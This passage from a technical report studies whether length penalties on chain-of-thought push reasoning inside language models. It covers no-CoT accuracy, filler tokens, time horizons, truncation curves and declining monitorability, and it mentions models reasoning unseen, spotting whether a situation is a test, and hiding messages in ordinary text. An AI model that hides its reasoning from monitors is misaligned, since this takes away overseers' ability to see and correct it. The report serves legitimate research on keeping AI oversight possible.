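| Penalised run B | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| No-penalty control | 80 | 42 | 38 |

Run A is as accurate as before with a CoT and 15 points more accurate without one, which suggests that reasoning has moved inside the model. Run B is no more accurate without a CoT and 15 points less accurate with one, so it has probably stopped writing steps that it needs and can't do internally. Yet the gap between the two accuracies fell from 50 to 35 points in both runs. A run that ended at 72% with a CoT and 37% without one would have the same gap, probably from a mix of the two causes. The gap alone can't distinguish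 these cases, so a report should always give both accuracies.

Before concluding that run B's drop in accuracy reflects lost ability, the investigator needs to ask the model to write out every step. If accuracy returns to about 80 per cent, the model can still do the problems but writes too little by default.

The control reached 42 per cent without a CoT, so only 3 points of run A's 15-point gain are due to the penalty. Under the assumptions used earlier, a study would need about 1,700 shared test questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small.

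Accuracy gains on different question sets aren't equivalent either, since a 5-point rise on hard problems may require much more new ability than the same rise on easy ones. One attempt at a common scale is to convert no-CoT scores into a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve the hardest problems the model can usually solve without written reasoning.

### When the format is the problem

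A model trained to reason at length gets little practice at answering without written reasoning. If it scores badly when it has to answer directly, it may be unable to solve the problems internally, or the unfamiliar format may be lowering its score. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's real ability, can therefore change the score greatly. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-397B to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without written reasoning, it got none right with no examples in the prompt and 90.6 per cent right with ten.

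The no-penalty control doesn't solve this problem, because a length penalty gives the model practice at short answers that the control never gets. In the invented example, suppose adding ten examples to the prompt raises the control from 42 to 45 per cent and leaves run A at 45. The 3 points credited to the penalty would then come from run A being more used to the format, and no reasoning would have moved. Poor elicitation is therefore likely to make migration look larger than it is.

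The usual remedy is few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question. Here each example has only a question and its answer, without reasoning. Greenblatt used ten, laid out as earlier turns in the conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, and every checkpoint can have the same examples. The examples should be the same kind of problem as those in the test, but not taken from the test itself.

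The best prompt is hard to predict. Greenblatt's second study included sums of two facts, such as an element's atomic number plus the age at which someone died. With no examples, Opus 4.5 got 64.7 per cent right. Repeating the question five times raised that to 84.7 per cent, and adding ten examples to the repeats raised it to 85.7. Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4, did better with the repeats alone than with both. It therefore makes sense to try several prompts on each checkpoint and keep whichever works best on it. The trial questions have to be separate from the test questions, because the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck.

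Light fine-tuning is a stronger remedy. The investigator briefly trains every checkpoint, including the control, on questions paired with only their final answers, then tests it without written reasoning. The training data must leave out written solutions. Wang and colleagues designed a training recipe to separate Qwen's thinking and no-think modes, but the no-think answers on MATH-500 still averaged 585 tokens because the training data for that mode contained written solutions.

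Fine-tuning can teach the ability it was supposed to reveal. Baherwani and colleagues cite 2024 work by Deng and others, who removed the CoT a step at a time during fine-tuning and got a model to over 50 per cent on GSM8K with no visible reasoning. Enough such training on every checkpoint could erase the difference between them that the investigator wants to measure. One precaution is to test after, say, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples. If accuracy jumps in the first few dozen examples and then levels off, that looks like the model learning the format, while a steady climb looks more like new ability, though there is no sharp line between the two.

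Few-shot prompting seems the better choice for the main result, with light fine-tuning as a check. If the penalised checkpoint is more accurate than the control under both, an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the difference. If the difference disappears after 50 fine-tuning examples, the format probably explains most of it.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

In a variant of the silent test, the investigator puts the same meaningless text, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, between each question and its answer. The model runs its layers at each of these positions, and the answer can draw on what it computed there. This adds room for parallel work but doesn't allow longer chains of dependent steps, because fixed filler can't feed a result back into the model as a written step does. Repeating the question has a similar effect, and it also lets the model read the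 beginning of the question after seeing the end.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's CoT with rows of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest CoT they had collected for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tests, and it dropped slightly on a couple of them. They concluded that the benefit of a CoT didn't come from extra computation alone.

Newer models do gain accuracy from filler or a repeated question. Greenblatt ran the test in December 2025 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems and on generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − …). All the models were given ten examples. For the competition problems, the filler was a count to 300, and the repeated version stated the question five times. For the arithmetic, the filler was a count to 100, and the repeated version stated the question ten times.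 The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Competition: plain | With filler | Repeated | Arithmetic: plain | With filler | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

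The gains for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model with a measurable gain, 2.7 points from repeating the question. More filler isn't always better. Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic score fell from 42.5 to 39.2 per cent when the filler count rose from 100 to 1,000. Filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2 to 31.8 per cent, though repeating the question instead raised it to 68.3.

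The effect is even larger on questions that chain facts together, such as the two-step question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Greenblatt found that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent on two-step questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-step ones.

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with a count to 100 and got mixed results. Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication, while the open models Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is the least trustworthy. That model's API (the interface outside developers use) doesn't allow a prefix, so the model probably reasoned in most of its responses, leaving only a few to score.

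A reader of Greenblatt's 2025 post suggested that the model might have answered better just because the prompt said the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 with the competition problems. When the prompt mentioned filler but none followed, accuracy was 45.8 per cent, about the same as the 45.2 per cent with the plain prompt. Accuracy was 50.4 per cent with unexplained filler and 51.1 per cent with filler described as "distractor tokens". The gain for this model therefore comes from the filler tokens rather than from how the prompt describes them.

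Baherwani and colleagues got the same result on multiplication. Opus 4.5 scored 80.7 per cent with filler and the explanation, 80.8 with filler but no explanation, and 71.8 with no filler. Moving the filler in front of the question removed most of the gain, leaving a score of 73.4 per cent. This fits the idea that the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, which it can't do before reading it.

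That explanation doesn't hold in every case. On multiplication without examples, Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler positions from reading the earlier text, including the question, and the gain remained, so those positions weren't working out the answer. The kind of filler matters too. With ten examples in the prompt, filler made of animal or fruit names reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6 per cent to zero. The model had abandoned the short answer format and started writing at length. Anyone who uses filler needs to check in each condition that the model still answers without writing out its reasoning, since the filler itself can change that.

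Testing a penalised model by making it answer at once may underestimate how much reasoning it can do internally in normal use. If the model normally still writes 100 tokens, it has 100 positions at which it can do unwritten work while it writes about something else, and answering at once removes them. A fairer test gives the model about as many filler tokens as the CoT it normally writes, and gives the control the same number. If the penalised checkpoint gains more from the filler than the control does, the penalty may have taught it to use such positions.

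So far there is little sign that training does this. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on problems with filler, and separately fine-tuned it on examples with filler. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but neither method gave a benefit that lasted into testing. They tried only one model, and it gained little from filler before training. Their reinforcement learning also didn't penalize CoT length, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of such a penalty.

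### What a rise in no-CoT accuracy proves

The penalised model may score higher than the control when both are tested without a CoT. If it wrote nothing before its answers, each model had its best prompt, and the difference is well outside the noise, then the penalised model can answer more of these questions than the control can without writing out its reasoning first.

A model that answers correctly without a CoT might still be remembering the answers. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 per cent of past AIME and similar competition problems right without a CoT, and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model that was working the problems out would do worse on harder ones, so Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of memorisation and built a new set of problems. Plotting no-CoT accuracy against difficulty is a quick way to check for memorisation.

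Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memory more firmly. They fine-tuned models on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. Nobody had written the combined answer down, so a right answer had to come from unwritten reasoning. The models failed when both facts were made up but could succeed when one was made up and the other was real. Facts learned in fine-tuning therefore seem harder to combine than facts learned in the original training, which makes a failure in this kind of test hard to interpret.

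Once memorization is ruled out, the rise in accuracy without written reasoning shows that the model can do more reasoning without writing it down. It doesn't show that the model does this when it is free to write. If that accuracy stays flat, the model may still have stopped writing out steps that it could always do silently.

Testing the missing step by itself gives better evidence of whether the model now does it internally. If the penalised model's solution to the theatre problem opens with "There are 279 usable seats", the investigator can ask each checkpoint for just the number of usable seats, with no working allowed. If the starting model already gets such questions right 95 per cent of the time, the penalty changed what the model writes but probably not what it can do. If the starting model gets 20 per cent right and the penalised model 90, while the control stays near 20, the penalty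 has probably taught the model to do the step internally. If the penalised model also fails when asked directly, yet keeps opening its solutions with the right number, the direct test is failing to detect something the model can do, most likely because of the format.

The gap doesn't measure how much a model relies on its text either. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the model in Lanham and colleagues gained only one point from writing a CoT. But cutting the CoT short changed its answers more than on any other test except AQuA, so the model was using what it wrote.

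## Expressing unwritten reasoning as a time or token horizon

A horizon is the difficulty at which a model answering without written reasoning (no-CoT) gets half the questions right. Researchers express that difficulty as the time a person would need, or as the number of reasoning tokens a fixed reference model has to write. This puts no-CoT scores from different tests on a common scale.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the method in 2025 for software tasks on which models could reason freely. That December, Greenblatt applied it to competition maths problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every nine months. The solving times were rough because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long a typical AIME entrant would take on each problem.

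### From scores to a horizon

The calculation needs a difficulty for every question and a record of which ones the model got right. The investigator then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as the questions get harder:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b · log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of a right answer, t is the number of minutes a person needs, and a and b are chosen to make the curve fit the results best. The curve crosses 50 per cent where a − b · log₂ t = 0, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of t counts the same, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 to 16.

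In this invented example, a model takes a test without a CoT before and after some training. The test has 600 questions, 100 at each of six difficulty levels.

| Time a person needs | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 92 | 95 |
| 1 minute | 82 | 88 |
| 2 minutes | 62 | 73 |
| 4 minutes | 38 | 50 |
| 8 minutes | 18 | 27 |
| 16 minutes | 8 | 12 |

The best fit before training has a ≈ 1.5 and b ≈ 1, which gives a horizon of 2^1.5, or 2.8 minutes. After training, a ≈ 2 and b is still about 1, so the horizon has grown by half a doubling, to 4 minutes. Testing only on 30-second questions would have shown a gain of 3 points, compared with 12 points on 4-minute questions.

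Multiple-choice scores need to be corrected for guessing first, because the curve assumes that success falls to zero on very hard questions. With four options, the usual correction replaces each score p with (p − 0.25) / 0.75, so a raw score of 62.5 per cent becomes 50 per cent.

With 600 questions, the standard error of the first horizon is about 0.1 doublings, and the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 2.4 to 3.3 minutes. That interval covers only the chance variation in which questions were in the test. The human times can also be wrong. If every time is double its true value, both horizons are doubled too, but the model has still gained half a doubling. Rough times are therefore good enough for comparing checkpoints, provided the errors don't depend on the kind of question, but not for claiming that a model can do three minutes' worth of human thinking without writing it out.

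### A horizon across 43 benchmarks

The broadest estimate comes from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026), which tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Its 43 benchmarks cover maths, coding, general knowledge, software tool use, and safety-relevant topics such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Ward and colleagues used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from writing out their reasoning before they answered.

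The time scale is meant to be the average time a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper but no help from a language model. Some benchmarks came with such data, and small trials with people provided it for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real human times.

The token scale measures a question's difficulty as the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. Taking the smallest number removes much of the padding. It probably also stretches the scale a little, because the figure is the shortest of eight successes for a question that o3-mini always gets right, but the length of a single success for one that it gets right only once. Ward and colleagues dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, and say that the models they tested rarely solved any of these without a CoT.

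GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes of human time, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Across the models, the time horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 167 to 691 days. The token horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval from 341 to 571. The token interval is much narrower partly because the calculation allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts.

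The interval for the doubling time, 167 to 691 days, is wide enough to imply growth over two years by a factor of anywhere from 2 to about 20. Ward and colleagues extend the middle estimate to project a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

METR's time horizon for software tasks, measured with written reasoning allowed, doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the horizon without it. At these rates, the horizon grows 16-fold with written reasoning and about 4-fold without it in two years. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from models writing out their reasoning. Up to GPT-5.5, models could do more and more without writing out their reasoning, but this was a shrinking share of what they could do overall.

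### How far to trust the minutes

Ward and colleagues checked whether the trend depended on their choice of questions or models. Doubling times for separate subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days, a range that includes Greenblatt's nine months, and leaving out any one model made little difference. When they kept only the questions with measured human times, the doubling time was 349 days, close to the main result, but the interval widened to 166 to 1,883 days. Most of the main result's precision therefore comes from times that a language model estimated.

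The evidence is weakest for the hardest questions. The main trend uses mostly questions with short answers, because a model writing a long program can reason in the comments. Among these, almost all the questions that take a person over half an hour come from one benchmark, in which the model has to spot sabotage in a record of another AI's work. Models do well on this benchmark, so Opus 4.7 appears to be good at questions that take a person under a minute, poor at five-minute ones and good again at hour-long ones. An S-shaped curve can't fit that pattern. Ward and colleagues later removed each benchmark in turn, and this didn't materially change the trend.

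The odd pattern also points to a problem with measuring reasoning in minutes. A person may need an hour for a long record mainly because reading is slow. A language model reads the whole text in parallel, and may then need only a short chain of dependent steps to notice that something is wrong. Human time includes both reading and reasoning, but the only steps a length penalty can move inside the model are those it used to write out. The token scale is probably closer to what an investigator wants, since a reference model has to write tokens to reason but not to read.

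Some of the benchmarks test recall of facts, so the horizon partly measures knowledge. However, Ward and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because answering immediately is unusual for reasoning models and better prompts might raise their scores. A test with no room for reasoning text also can't detect reasoning that a model might hide in innocent-looking output.

They also say that the horizon measures what a model could do unseen, which may be far more than it does. They think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for long-term scheming. They suggest that AI companies track the horizon routinely, since the tests need little computing power.

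### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

The next large model, GPT-6 Astra, went far above the trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated its no-CoT horizon at about 30 minutes on maths problems, according to the safety testing document OpenAI published with the model in September 2026. AISI had little time for the test and warned that the estimate might be too high because of contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

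In December AISI published a wider report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

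These minutes shouldn't go on the same chart as the 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, because Ward and colleagues averaged over many subjects and ordinary solvers, while AISI used only maths and assumed a fast solver. An ordinary person would take longer on the same problems, so a given number of minutes is, if anything, harder for a model to reach on AISI's measure.

The comparison within AISI's own series is more useful. The difference between 30 and 40 minutes is only 0.4 doublings, which matters little on this scale. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every 373 days, that would take 2.8 years. Even at 167 days, the fast end of the interval, it would take 15 months, but GPT-5.5 and Astra both came out in 2026.

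Contamination can lengthen the measured horizon without any improvement in reasoning. Suppose the invented model with a horizon of 2.8 minutes has memorised a fifth of the questions at every difficulty. It now gets 26 of the 16-minute questions right instead of 8, and 50 of the 4-minute ones instead of 38. Refitting the curve gives a horizon of about 4.8 minutes. The curve also flattens, with b falling from 1 to about 0.7, because the model can recall a memorised answer as easily for a hard question as for an easy one. An unusually flat curve is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation.

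Memorisation would have to be extensive to explain all of Astra's jump. If AISI's curve is about as steep as the invented one, a model with a true horizon of 6 minutes would get about 6 per cent of 40-minute problems right by reasoning. To reach 50 per cent, it would have to have memorised the answers to nearly half of them. This is possible, since Opus 4.5 had apparently memorised most of the AIME problems Greenblatt first tried. Testing Astra on newly written problems would help to settle the question, but researchers outside OpenAI can't easily do this because the company doesn't offer the public a version with reasoning switched off.

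A real increase seems likely, but its size is uncertain. If there was one, its cause still needs explaining, and a length penalty is only one possibility.

### Better prediction as a cause

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had any reinforcement learning. Its predictions are usually measured by log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a sample of text. A lower value means better prediction. If the probability is always 1/8, the log-perplexity is ln 8, or about 2.08. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing blindly among eight tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) discusses Pachocki's November 2026 proposal to use log-perplexity to compare developers' models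 and inform shared safety standards.

Better prediction should plausibly bring more unwritten reasoning, because people often write down a result without the working. A web page might say that a theatre with 279 usable seats at 6 dollars takes 1,674 dollars a night, without showing the multiplication. To predict "1,674", the model has to multiply inside the forward pass. Training on text rewards each correct prediction like this, even without a length penalty.

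This account fits OpenAI's finding, also from November, that models answer better without a CoT when their base model predicts text better. Pachocki and colleagues used no-CoT ability as one of two proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, and they call both imperfect. They link reinforcement learning and training on model-written text mainly to the other proxy, how well a model can control what it writes in its CoT. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as they get more intelligent, which would happen whether or not anyone rewarded brevity.

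In December 2026, draganover extended the evidence to other developers in the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. draganover argues that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT ability of the finished models built on it, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, draganover checked 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

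According to the digest, the analysis also excluded any Claude model that reasoned when it wasn't supposed to on more than 10 per cent of the questions. For the other models, it marked such answers as wrong. This can lower a model's accuracy by at most 10 points, which is much safer than discarding the violations, but 10 points is still a lot when two models have similar accuracy.

A correlation across models doesn't prove that perplexity is the cause. Models that predict text better are usually larger, and larger models often have more layers. They also tend to be newer, with more maths in their training data and more reinforcement learning afterwards. A firmer test would train base models with the same architecture for different lengths of time, give each the same short training in answering questions, and compare their horizons. The exact cause matters less for studying length pressure,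 because whether it is perplexity, size or data, it was in place before any length penalty began.

### Looped layers as a cause

Architecture is the other main candidate. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes the text through some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. If a model has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 twice, each token gets 60 layers of sequential computation with no extra parameters. Hashim explains that this is commercially appealing because a developer can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

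How much looping contributed to Astra's result is disputed. OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and says the architecture had little to do with it. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping made Astra's reasoning shorter. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it backtracks less and needs to write out less reasoning. Raschka points out that in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

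That argument explains the length of Astra's CoTs fairly well. A correction that disappears because the model no longer makes the mistake is neither padding nor a step that moved inside the model. But the argument explains little about the horizon, because the no-CoT test gives the model no room to write out corrections. A model whose horizon rises from 6 minutes to 30 or 40 on that test is doing more, or doing it more reliably, inside its forward passes.

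The evidence for looping is Astra's distance from the perplexity trend. Astra appears close to the trend line on OpenAI's chart, but Barlark reports that OpenAI included Astra when fitting the line, and that draganover refitted it without Astra. The model was then about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above on another. Including Astra matters because a model at the far end of the chart, with the lowest perplexity, pulls the fitted line towards itself and so looks less unusual than it is.

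This is a good reason to think that something besides perplexity changed with Astra, but it is weaker evidence that the change was looping. The standard deviation is uncertain because each chart has only a handful of earlier models, so the 6.6 figure is less precise than it looks. Contamination would also push a model above the line, as would training that gave it practice at short answers, including training with a length penalty. A developer could test these explanations on a small scale by training a looped and an unlooped model on the same data.

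### Comparing products and comparing checkpoints

Suppose a company releases a model whose CoTs are 40 per cent shorter than its predecessor's and whose no-CoT horizon is twice as long. Training for brevity may have moved reasoning inside the model. But the new model probably also has a better base model, and may have a different architecture, and either could have doubled the horizon by itself. Or the extra ability might have come first, and the CoTs got shorter because the model no longer had to write so much. Comparing successive products can't show which of these happened, however carefully someone measures their horizons.

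Checkpoints from a single starting model avoid the problem because every run has the same base model and architecture. Suppose the horizon is 2.8 minutes at the start, 4 minutes after training with a length penalty, and 3.6 minutes in the no-penalty control. The penalised model gained 0.5 doublings, but the control gained 0.35 from reinforcement learning alone. The penalty accounts for the remaining 0.15, which is an increase of about 11 per cent in the horizon. If each run answered a separate set of 600 questions, that increase is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the investigator would need around 4,500 questions per run, or fewer if both runs answered the same ones.

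An investigator who uses the token scale has to measure each question's difficulty once, with one reference model, and use those figures for every checkpoint. If the investigator remeasured difficulty with the penalised model's own CoTs, and that model wrote half as many tokens on every question, all the difficulties would halve. The model's horizon would then seem to halve too, even if it answered as many questions without a CoT as before.

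The choice of base model still matters in a controlled experiment, because models differ in how much they could do silently before the penalty began. A small open model with a horizon of 20 seconds has few written steps that it could do silently instead. A model with a horizon of many minutes may have hundreds, and under a length penalty it could stop writing them without any rise in its horizon. Results from small models may therefore understate the same penalty's effect on a frontier model. Repeating the experiment on two or three base models with different starting horizons would test this.

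## Cutting the reasoning short: early answers and truncation curves

Making a model answer immediately removes all of its written reasoning, while a truncation test removes only the later part. The investigator cuts the chain of thought off at successive points, makes the model answer from what remains, and records how often that answer matches the one it gave after the full text. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half probably did not affect the answer.

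A model that does more reasoning internally should need less of its text, so cutting that text short seems a good way to detect migration. But length penalties badly distort the single number researchers usually use to summarise the results. That number can double when a model has only dropped padding, or stay the same even though reasoning has moved inside the model.

### An answer after every sentence

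Lanham and colleagues ran the test in 2023 on the same assistant model and the same eight multiple-choice tests as their accuracy comparison. They sampled 100 CoTs for each question and split them into sentences. The model then had to answer with none of the reasoning, with the first sentence, with the first two, and so on up to the full CoT. Each time, they read off the probability the model gave each option, so it couldn't continue reasoning before it answered.

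The truncation curve plots the match rate against the share of the CoT the model had seen. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between that curve and a match rate of 100 per cent. Suppose a CoT has n steps, and m_k is the match rate, from 0 to 1, after the first k of them. Joining the points with straight lines gives

AOC = (1/n) · [(1 − m_0)/2 + (1 − m_1) + … + (1 − m_(n−1)) + (1 − m_n)/2]

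If the model always gives its final answer without any of the reasoning, the AOC is 0. The longer the reasoning keeps changing the answer, the higher the AOC.

On AQuA, the algebra test, the AOC was 0.44. The CoT changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, and the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences. On the easy science questions, the AOC was 0.02, and the CoT changed fewer than 10 per cent of the answers. AOC had little correlation with how much a CoT improved accuracy, and a model can depend on reasoning that makes its answers worse. HellaSwag and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, both had an AOC of 0.12, but writing a CoT lowered accuracy on HellaSwag and raised it on MMLU.

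Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often a model's answer with the full CoT differed from its answer without one. On seven of the eight tests, the answer changed more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion, so the larger model could more often reach its answer without the text.

Those CoTs averaged four sentences. A current reasoning model may write several thousand tokens on one maths problem, so the same procedure produces hundreds of cut points, and the answer often changes back and forth from one cut to the next.

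### When reasoning models settle on an answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made several open models answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded the last point at which the answer changed. Their results for Qwen3-4B are below.

| Task | Answer never changed | Changes per question | Share of tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
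| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Maths with numeric answers | 19% | 7.2 | 43% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Choosing a software tool | 98% | 0.2 | 41% |

The last column seems to exclude questions where the answer never changed, because otherwise the figure for choosing a tool would be close to 100 per cent.

Many of the changes lasted only a sentence or two, and one stray answer near the end can make the model look as if it settled late. Datta and colleagues therefore also did a second count, which included a new answer only if it held for several sentences in a row. On the maths problems, this reduced the number of changes from 7.2 to 1.6 per question and raised the share of tokens after the last change from 43 to 52 per cent.

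*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) finds a later settling point, measured as the share of the CoT a model needs before its answer stops changing. The most common value was about 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500 and about 0.9 on GPQA and AIME 2024, but near 0 on NQ, a set of factual questions. On similarly hard tests, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, Datta and colleagues found that 32 to 67 per cent of the tokens came after the last change of answer, which would put the settling point at 0.33 to 0.68. Part of the disagreement is due to Datta and colleagues reporting averages rather than most common values, but differences in the models and in how brief changes of answer are treated may explain more of it. Settling points are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured.

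*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) finds the step where the right answer first appears in the text, which requires no forced answers. In over half of the samples, the model continued for a significant number of steps after that point, and more capable models did no better.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cut short the CoTs of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and forced them to answer. For comparison, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the text so far had committed to an answer. On MMLU questions, forced answers were accurate from the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's forced answers and Gemini's readings improved together. The average difference between the slopes of the two curves was 0.505 for R1 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between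 the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.334 and 0.185.

This comparison is worth running on penalised checkpoints. If forced answers get further ahead of what a reader can find in the text, but not in the no-penalty control, the model can reach more of its answers without the written steps. The comparison works best on questions that need several steps. On MMLU, the lead probably comes mostly from recalling facts.

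The results also show how much text a length penalty can remove without removing needed reasoning. If a third or more of the tokens come after the answer has settled, a model can cut its CoTs by a third just by stopping sooner. Some of the late text is useful, though. When Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens early, using a signal from its activations to choose the moment, it lost up to 2 per cent in accuracy, presumably because it would have used some of those tokens to correct mistakes.

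### How a shorter text distorts the area

AOC divides by the length of the CoT, which a length penalty changes. In an invented example, a model writes eight steps. It gives its final answer 40 per cent of the time with no reasoning, 55, 70 and 85 per cent of the time after one, two and three steps, and always from the fourth step on. The area over the curve is 0.60/2 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.2 steps, and dividing by eight gives an AOC of 0.15.

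| What the model does | Match rate after 0, 1, 2 … written steps | AOC | Area in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all eight steps | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Drops the four idle steps | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 1 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Also does the first two steps internally | 0.70, 0.85, 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

When the model drops the four idle steps, its AOC doubles, although it does the same work internally. Someone reading only the AOC would conclude that the answer had come to depend more on the text. If the model then also does the first two steps internally, the AOC falls back to 0.15, and a comparison with the original model would show no change. The area measured in steps correctly shows whether the internal work changed in both cases.

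Datta and colleagues' results contain a real case of this. They ran GPT-OSS-20B with the same weights at high and medium reasoning effort. On the maths problems, lowering the effort cut the number of tokens after the answer last changed from 824 to 307, and their share of the text from 40 to 25 per cent. At medium effort the model had mostly just stopped sooner after settling on an answer, which makes it seem to settle later on a relative scale.

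Averaging across CoT lengths can also be misleading. Lanham and colleagues calculated AOC separately for each CoT length and weighted the results by how common each length was. Suppose three-sentence CoTs have an AOC of 0.10 and six-sentence ones 0.30. If training changes the mix from half of each to 80 per cent short ones, the average falls from 0.20 to 0.14 even though neither curve has changed. Calculating the change for each question before averaging helps.

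### What to plot instead

The investigator should plot each curve twice, once against the share of the CoT and once against the absolute position from the start. Tokens are a poor unit for absolute position, because a model that writes the same steps in half as many tokens will halve its area in tokens. Steps are better, and intermediate results are better still where the problem has them. In the theatre problem, the investigator can cut after 408 (all the seats) and after 279 (the usable ones), which mark the same points in the reasoning whether the solution is wordy or terse. If a penalised model never writes 408, the investigator should record the missing step, because it may be a case of migration.

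Agreement with the final answer also needs to be plotted alongside accuracy. Suppose the starting model's answer at the halfway point matches its final answer 60 per cent of the time, and after training this rises to 75 per cent. The rise could mean that the model works out the answer sooner, or that it corrects fewer of its early mistakes. If its halfway answers are right 50 per cent of the time both before and after training, but its final accuracy has dropped from 80 to 65 per cent, the model is keeping wrong answers that it used to correct.

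Even a correctness curve shows only the net effect of the reasoning text. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave partial reasoning from seven recent models to Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options in one pass without writing anything. Compared with seeing the question alone, reading the first 10 per cent of the reasoning changed 6.2 per cent of Jev's answers from wrong to right and 3.7 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.5 points. Reporting both figures shows how much the text changes the answers.

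The plot should also mark where the answer first appears in the text. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning on AIME problems. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5 per cent of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the text already contained the answer. When they could continue the reasoning, 88 per cent came before that point. On hard maths, a truncation curve may therefore mostly show where the answer is written down, because any reader can copy it from there. Evidence of unwritten reasoning has to come from the part of the curve before the answer appears.

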